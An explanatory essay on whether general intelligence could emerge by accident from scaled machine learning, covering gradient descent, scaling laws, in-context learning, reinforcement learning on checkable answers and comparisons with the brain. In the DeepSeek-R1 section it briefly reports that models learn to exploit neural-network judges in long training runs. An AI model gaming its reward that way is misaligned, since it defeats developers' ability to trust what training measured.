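# Could general intelligence emerge by accident from scaled machine learning, and what does the human brain tell us about replicating it?

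## What "general intelligence by accident" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Early attempts at machine intelligence often relied on rules that people wrote down. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. The systems that now come closest to AGI are large neural networks, programs with a great many adjustable numbers, trained mostly to predict text. They turned out to be able to translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, although nobody had written rules for these tasks.

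The designer of a bridge can usually explain what each beam is for. Ordinary software is similar in that a food delivery app lets its user tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with language models. When one summarises a financial document, he writes, its makers have no precise idea why it chooses one word over another. This is because of how these systems are made.

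### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns text or pictures, encoded as numbers, into other numbers that represent a prediction. The calculation passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training can change. Large models have many billions of parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

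The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are during training. For a model that predicts text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the probability was 0.8, the loss is about 0.2.

Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly while all the others stayed put. It then moves every parameter a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss. In symbols:

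new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a parameter, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, and η (the learning rate) is a small number that sets the step size.

A toy case with one parameter shows the whole procedure. Suppose the model computes w × x, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, and the loss, measured as squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step raises w to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.1. After enough repetitions, w settles at 3. A programmer chose the form of the calculation, the example and the step size, but the value 3 came from the repeated adjustments.

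A large model goes through the same loop with billions of parameters and an enormous number of examples. Unlike the 3 in the toy case, which clearly means "multiply by three", a single parameter in a large model usually has no meaning that anyone can identify.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model works through a huge body of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text itself supplies the right answer, so developers can use as much as they can gather without anyone labeling it. In a September 2026 interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that this narrow-sounding task is special because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Amodei claimed more broadly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that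 relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data. Scaling laws are the formulas that track how loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as computation and data increase.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and each receives a score, which might come from a program that checks a mathematical result or from a second model that imitates human preferences. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This only works well if the model sometimes does something worth rewarding, which is one reason pretraining matters so much. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it later tries out ideas, and so learns faster from them. According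 to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from refinements after the initial training.

### Neurons, synapses and the cortex

Neural networks take their name and rough design from the brain. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and when enough of them arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The pulse reaches other cells at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which neuroscientists regard as a large part of learning. A weight in an artificial network is a crude counterpart of a synapse's strength.

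By the usual counts, which Gawrylewski repeats in *The brain, solved*, the human brain has upward of 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses. That is more than a thousand synapses per neuron. She gives 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections for the fruit fly, whose brain an international consortium has mapped in full. A human brain therefore has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and two million times as many connections.

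The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, a sheet a few millimetres thick. Perception, language and deliberate reasoning depend heavily on it, but it holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement. The number of neurons in a part of the brain is therefore a poor guide to how much that part contributes to thought.

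The human brain is the one general intelligence that everyone agrees exists, and it evolved without anyone aiming at it, understanding it or foreseeing it. People who talk about AGI arriving "by accident" may mean that nobody would be aiming at it, that nobody would understand it, or that nobody would foresee it, which are separate claims.

### Three senses of "by accident"

Something can be an accident because nobody was aiming at it. The leading laboratories are plainly aiming at AGI as a whole, so if they built it, it would not be an accident in this sense. OpenAI says in its charter that it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and its chief executive Sam Altman (2026) gives AGI the same place in the company's mission in *Our principles*.

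Particular abilities can be unplanned even when general intelligence is the goal. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. Musser reports that they based this on language models' ability to do things for which nobody had directly trained them. OpenAI may want general intelligence, but the loss in pretraining measures only errors in predicting the next token, and the model picks up other abilities because they help with that. Reinforcement learning brings the training goal closer to the developer's, since a developer who rewards working software is clearly aiming at programming skill. If developers have seen one model gain unplanned abilities and train a larger one in the hope of more, the new abilities are not entirely accidental, even if the developers could not have listed them beforehand.

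General intelligence could also be accidental in the sense that its makers do not understand what they have made. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, says that these systems are grown more than they are built. Developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms that produce the systems' behavior form during training. Amodei was calling for more research into those mechanisms, so he had a reason to stress how little is known, but he also had a reason not to, since the admission reflects poorly on his company.

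The ignorance is also partial. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. They could also follow some chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so those identified so far would be a small fraction.

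A planned success can be an accident in this sense. Brewers made beer on purpose for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Similarly, a laboratory could set out to build AGI and succeed without being able to explain why it works.

An ability can also be accidental in the sense that nobody foresaw it, or nobody foresaw it so soon. ARC Prize, an organisation that designs puzzle tests for AI, recently misjudged an ability in this way. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games without instructions, and before the launch its staff expected that AI systems would need many more moves than people, even when they solved a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest model used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. A well-informed outside group therefore guessed wrong, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI was surprised, so it is important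 to ask who failed to foresee an ability. Altman expects the emergent behaviours of AI to become harder to predict as the technology advances.

Developers can have foresight without understanding. Scaling laws let them forecast a model's loss before they train it, but do not show what will go on inside it. Developers can also work towards an ability for years without knowing when it will appear. Whether AGI could emerge by accident therefore depends on which sense of "accident" is meant. In the first sense, the answer is already no for the overall goal. The second and third senses are still open, and they matter more to anyone deciding how far to trust such a system or when to prepare for it.

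### What would count as AGI

People who say AGI has arrived, or never will, also often mean different things by it. In September 2026 Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. According to R&D World, Huang had earlier used a modest one, which was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

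Three widely used definitions are more careful. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different standard, "generally smarter than humans". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, visual processing and the storage of new memories, and weights them equally, with a total score of 100% counting as AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

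These definitions can classify the same machine differently. A system with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and none for storing new memories would score 90% and fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. It might still outperform people at most paid work, if firms can use written notes and databases in place of a memory, and it would then be AGI by OpenAI's charter. Conversely, a machine exactly as able as a well-educated adult would score 100% but fall short of the charter's definition, because most well-educated adults could not do the job of a tax lawyer or a chip designer, let alone do it better than the people who hold it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

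Efficiency is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether earlier training counts as part of the learning. Astra needed few moves to learn each of ARC Prize's games, but only after training on far more text than any person could read. Joscha Bach, who took up AGI research before it was fashionable, evidently thinks that training should count. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI either, but the reason it gives is the narrow scope of its own test.

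Forecasts also depend on the definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor", though the two sound like nearly the same event to most people.

Some researchers would stop using humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Most of the dispute is still about matching humans, though the paper may be right about the word "general". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. "AGI" without a qualifier is best understood in that broad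 sense, which includes the ability to learn.

The choice of definition also determines how accidental AGI would be. If open-ended competence with language is enough, general intelligence emerged some years ago as a by-product of next-word prediction. If a general intelligence must keep learning from its own experience, as people do, pretraining may not supply everything it needs, and someone may have to add the missing part deliberately.

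### Four positions

Even with the definition fixed, researchers disagree about what general intelligence would require. The boldest view is that today's kind of network will become generally intelligent with only more computation, data and parameters. A more common view among people who build these systems is that scale will be enough when combined with methods such as reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning, tools and memory. Others hold that general intelligence needs a system that learns differently from today's networks, however much computation is available. The most sceptical position is that no system, whatever its design, can acquire a human-like mind by learning from data.

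## The case that scale is enough

The history of AI provides much of the support for the view that today's networks need only more computation, data and parameters. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), who helped to found reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research and found that people repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helped for a while, but then simpler methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use the special structure of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal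 tract.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation can rely on little except human knowledge, but far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of any amount.

This history supports general methods, but it doesn't show that any particular one will produce general intelligence. In each of Sutton's cases, someone still had to find the method that scaled. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), adds that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Sutton has since doubted that language models will lead to AGI.

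In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the name "prosaic AGI" for a system built with existing methods that could replicate human behaviour without a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Such a system would be an accident in the sense that its makers would not understand it. Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. He mainly argued that safety researchers should study this case first, because they could already write code that might produce such a system given enough computing power.

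Four years later, the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern (2020) made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales and works for many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern compares this to human brains, which look like scaled-up primate brains. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each component of a mind, although each component can then scale.

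### Why prediction might require understanding

The argument for the strong version is that predicting varied data well requires a model of whatever produced it, and that larger networks, trained on more data, predict better. If both premises are true, a large enough network should develop a model of the world and of the people who write about it, which would be a large part of general intelligence.

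Gwern supports the link between prediction and understanding by describing what a network learns as its loss falls during training. The loss is measured in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms, so a network that guesses blindly among 256 possible characters scores 8. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the score to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2, the network produces a few sentences at a time that sound human.

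After that, the remaining errors are rare but interesting. A network that guesses at random between "he" and "she" does barely 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right, but any reader would notice the difference. By Gwern's figures, people score about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the networks of 2020. That gap would include cases where the network loses track of who is dead or predicts that ice cream will melt in a freezer. Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

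A network could also reduce its error by memorising. Gwern argues that memorising works well early in training and on small datasets, but becomes inefficient later. A table of a few thousand sums takes up less of a network than a general procedure for addition, but a table of an internet's worth of arithmetic would take up far more. This is a plausible account of why more data might lead to deeper learning, but it is a conjecture about what training does.

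Gwern admits that the argument also has a gap, because it describes what a perfect predictor would need and no actual network is perfect. Training might require more text than exists, or a network might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern found the argument too much like a magic trick to be convincing until someone built a large enough network.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, raises a different objection. The believer says that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centred view of evolution. The sceptic replies that the training process compressed the data, and that a model can possess the result without being able to produce it. The sceptic adds that knowing some biology does not make a modern reader much more intelligent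 than Plato. This matters if general intelligence includes the ability to learn, because a model could contain a great deal of compressed knowledge and still be poor at forming new ideas.

### In-context learning

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, made the hypothesis persuasive. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and an architecture that was already two years old. Many researchers had expected the gains from size to tail off before that point. Gwern, who had expected a smaller model, was also surprised.

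GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A user might type a few English words, each with its French translation, and then an English word on its own. The model would continue the pattern by translating that word. Nobody had trained it separately for translation, and its parameters did not change as it processed the examples. In-context learning also worked for simple arithmetic, unscrambling anagrams and analogy questions from a university entrance test.

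OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, and nobody had designed its architecture to learn new tasks from context. Researchers had assumed that this ability would need a special design, but it emerged as the model got larger. Gwern argues that internet text contains so many small, slightly different tasks that learning to infer the task from its context becomes easier than learning each one separately.

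The ability to learn from a prompt was also unforeseen. OpenAI had forecast that the loss would keep falling, but Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that this ability would appear where it did. How abruptly such abilities appear is disputed. This kind of learning is limited, because the model loses what it picks up once the prompt is gone, unless someone stores it elsewhere. The ability is strong evidence that scale can produce abilities nobody designed, but weaker evidence that scale can produce all the abilities people have.

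### How loss falls with scale

The premise that larger networks predict better has the most evidence behind it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. They advised that, with ten times the computing budget, the model should be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the budget.

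They tested this by spending the same computation as DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but read 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, they give:

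L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so training the larger model takes 100 times as much computation. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and 1.81 to about 16%. The perfect predictor would get about 18%. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore closes half of the gap in loss between the smaller model and the perfect predictor. Another hundredfold increase would close half of what was left, lowering the loss by only 0.06.

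Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. This was partly because the exponent β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original researchers confirmed. The program had also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the same step lowers the predicted loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. The corrected floor, E, is higher, which leaves about a third less room for improvement than the published constants suggested.

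The corrected formula still supports the practical advice to train on around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. A separate reconstruction in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also supports increasing parameters and data together.

Extrapolation is a bigger problem than the rounding. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for all the curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the standard procedure picks. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, curves that fit equally well differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation they implied was needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread came from poor fitting, which Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a way to fix, but in a synthetic example two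 nearly perfect fits still differed by a factor of about 75.

Forecasting is still possible. As Patel notes, OpenAI reported that it had predicted the performance of GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. But a smooth curve through past results could continue in many ways, and the scaling hypothesis depends on how it continues.

### What a lower loss means

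Even if the loss keeps falling, it isn't obvious how much more capable the model becomes. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant, so a model could gain a valuable ability while its loss hardly changed. It could also lower its loss by memorising more football results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, which is why researchers also run separate tests.

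Models with lower loss have usually done better on those tests. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Patel's sceptic objects that many of the questions ask for facts a search engine would find immediately, so a model trained on the internet should do well on them whether or not it can reason.

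The sceptic also says that language models already predict the next token better than people do. If that is right, it is a problem for the argument from prediction. Gwern had suggested that a model which predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it as a person does, yet the models of 2023 were plainly not general intelligences. A defender could reply that the comparison is unfair, because people are bad at putting probabilities on words and don't write by guessing tokens. That defence seems reasonable, but it also weakens the original argument, because we can then learn little from human prediction scores about how much understanding a given loss requires.

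The strongest reply to the worry about diminishing returns is that the last improvements may matter most. Gwern compares them to decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone handles the ordinary ones well, but a single bad choice among millions can put someone in jail. If intelligence shows mainly in rare and difficult cases, a fall of 0.06 in the average loss could mean either a large or a small gain in ability, and the scaling formula does not distinguish between the two.

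### Do models learn what produced the data?

Researchers can test the link between prediction and understanding more directly by training a network on data from a simple world, then looking for a representation of that world inside the network. Patel's believer cites an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "E3 D3", without giving it the rules or showing it the board. They then trained a second, much smaller network to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy.

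The second network might have been working out the board for itself, so the researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal activity to correspond to a different board. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using the representation. This supports the premise fairly well for Othello, but the game has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and tracking the board is close to the only way to predict legal moves.

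Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a less encouraging result with planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict a planet's path accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force acting on the planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, because the orbits come from Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, the formula that best described its forces looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

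A model can evidently predict orbits well without learning the law that produced them. Kepler likewise described the paths of the planets long before Newton explained them. But the experiment doesn't refute the scaling hypothesis, which is a claim about large networks and varied data. A rule for orbits is enough for a network trained only on orbits. A common law would be more useful to a network that also had to predict tides, falling apples and cannonballs. Whether such a network would find that law remains an open question after both experiments.

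A further difficulty with training on text is that the people who wrote it had already done much of the work of forming concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the same number of tokens, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. This is a hypothesis about where such systems might stop. It bears more on discovery than on matching an ordinary educated person, who would not have arrived at relativity either.

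### Running out of data and power

Even if scale would be enough in principle, there may not be enough data to keep scaling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. Under the rule that parameters and data should grow together, this growth also requires data to double every year, but people do not write twice as much each year. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

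The pressure on data is in one respect worse than the Chinchilla rule implies. The rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

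Patel's sceptic puts the shortfall at a factor of 100,000. This is based on an estimate that a model would need about 10^35 operations of training to write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a human one. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would take roughly 400,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate extrapolates scaling curves across many powers of ten, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found large ambiguities when extrapolating by a factor of 300. The real requirement could be far smaller or far larger. The sceptic's more modest claim, that a couple of twofold improvements in efficiency won't close a gap of several powers of ten, holds up better.

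Developers could respond to a shortage of training data in several ways. They can train on the same text more than once, though *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that each repetition helps less. They can add images, audio and especially video, whose supply is larger but also grows too slowly if only people produce it. They can have models generate data, which leads to worse models if done naively but may work if developers use extra computation to find good answers and train only on those. Or they can let models learn by acting in simulations, where more computation yields more experience. Genewein and colleagues consider all of these and conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

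Power and money also limit scaling. Of the fourfold annual growth, better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in computation per dollar, and rising investment for about 2.5. At that rate, investment grows almost 100-fold in five years. Suppose a developer's data centres now draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a dollar's worth of chips continues to use the same amount of electricity. In five years the data centres would need nearly 100 gigawatts, around a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but spending and power use seem unlikely to grow at this rate for very long. Moving data between thousands of chips can also become a bottleneck before electricity does.

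The usual answer is that AI will pay for its own expansion and that algorithms keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Including hardware and investment, they estimate that "effective" computation grows roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold by the end of the decade if nothing slows it. They think it is equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by then.

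Better algorithms are not scaling in the strict sense, however, and neither is learning from simulations or from answers that a model has generated and checked. A defender of pure scale who relies on any of these has conceded part of the argument. Genewein and colleagues say that more pretraining alone will not be sufficient for AGI, and they report a fairly broad consensus that something is missing even with today's standard additions to pretraining. Patel estimated in 2023 that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, had a 70% chance of producing AGI by 2040.

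## The case for scale plus added methods

Most people who build large models think that pretraining supplies most of what AGI needs and that a handful of further methods will supply the rest. They disagree about how many of those methods already exist.

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs. In an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he named continual learning (learning new things after training without losing old ones), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once, and better long-term planning. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but thought it more likely that it wouldn't be. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, and disagreed with Yann LeCun, who considers them a dead end. In February 2026 he put AGI five to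 eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed more shortcomings when he spoke to Patel in October 2025. He said that AI agents, which are models that take actions to carry out tasks, could not yet remember what a user told them, use a computer reliably or work well enough with images and sound. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix. He also compared parts of a language model to parts of the brain, and asked what in the model corresponded to the hippocampus, which helps people form lasting memories.

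Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, went further a month later. He told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. His view is close to that of people who want a different kind of learning system, although he still expected present methods to improve for some time.

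### Reasoning step by step

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, however hard the question. This is a problem when the answer depends on a long chain of intermediate results. If the model writes those results down, they become part of its input for later tokens. For example, to multiply 47 by 86, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then only has to add the two to get 4,042.

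At first, users prompted this behaviour with phrases such as "Let's think step by step". In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Developers could then improve results by using more computation while a model was answering, as well as during training. Nearly all leading models now work this way.

Each further gain takes much more computation. The futurist Ramez Naam observes that many test scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the computation used for reasoning. If going from 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 10,000 adds ten points to a score, the next ten points would take 100,000 tokens.

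### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A prompt can only call up ways of reasoning that a model already has. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise, and it works best where a program can check the answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) describe an unusually pure use of this method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a pretrained model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without first showing it any worked solutions.

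The reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. A program checked answers against known solutions or, for code, ran tests. The instructions required the model to reason before answering but didn't specify how, and no part of the reward was for the quality of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

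For each question, the model produced 16 attempts. The training algorithm scored each attempt against the others:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt is correct, it scores about +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

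The score also applies to a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces its wrong turns as much as the steps that corrected them. Karpathy considers this very wasteful and doubts that people learn to reason this way.

Even so, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. (An earlier preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%.) Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both results are far above the average for human competitors.

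The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its results, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the passages where it reconsidered its work. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides twice and reaching a fourth-degree polynomial, it stopped, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

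The researchers did not reward checking itself. It became more common because attempts that included it were more often correct. The researchers did have some influence, though. About four fifths of the way through training, they doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was less impressive outside these subjects. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, and added example conversations and rewards based on human preferences to the training. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general requests, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero, but it did barely better in the mathematics competition, at 79.8%. The general-purpose assistant therefore took a good deal of deliberate work, whereas the mathematical reasoning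 had come mostly from the simple reward.

Guo and colleagues expect this kind of training to surpass people at any task a program can reliably check. Programs can't reliably check whether writing is good, or much of what people do at work, where results can take years to appear and experts disagree about them. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to the others. Sutskever compared today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. The student wins competitions, but someone who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well might have the better career.

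### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that reinforcement learning, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, rather than teaching it to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared pretrained models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

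The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but on every set of problems that Yue and colleagues tried, the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts at each.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 5% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model no longer uses the approach that B needs. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained one will solve only A.

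A model that guesses hundreds of times could hit on the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in one set. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. For the trained model it was 23 out of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

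Several groups have disputed this conclusion. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed however often it tried. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so this was not a comparison with pretraining alone. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of their starting models even with many attempts, though the researchers relied on another model to judge the reasoning. The title of a 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, also contradicts the conclusion. A curriculum is a planned order of problems, usually from easier to harder. It could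 plausibly help because a model that never succeeds gets no useful training signal, and learning to solve easier problems may enable it to solve harder ones.

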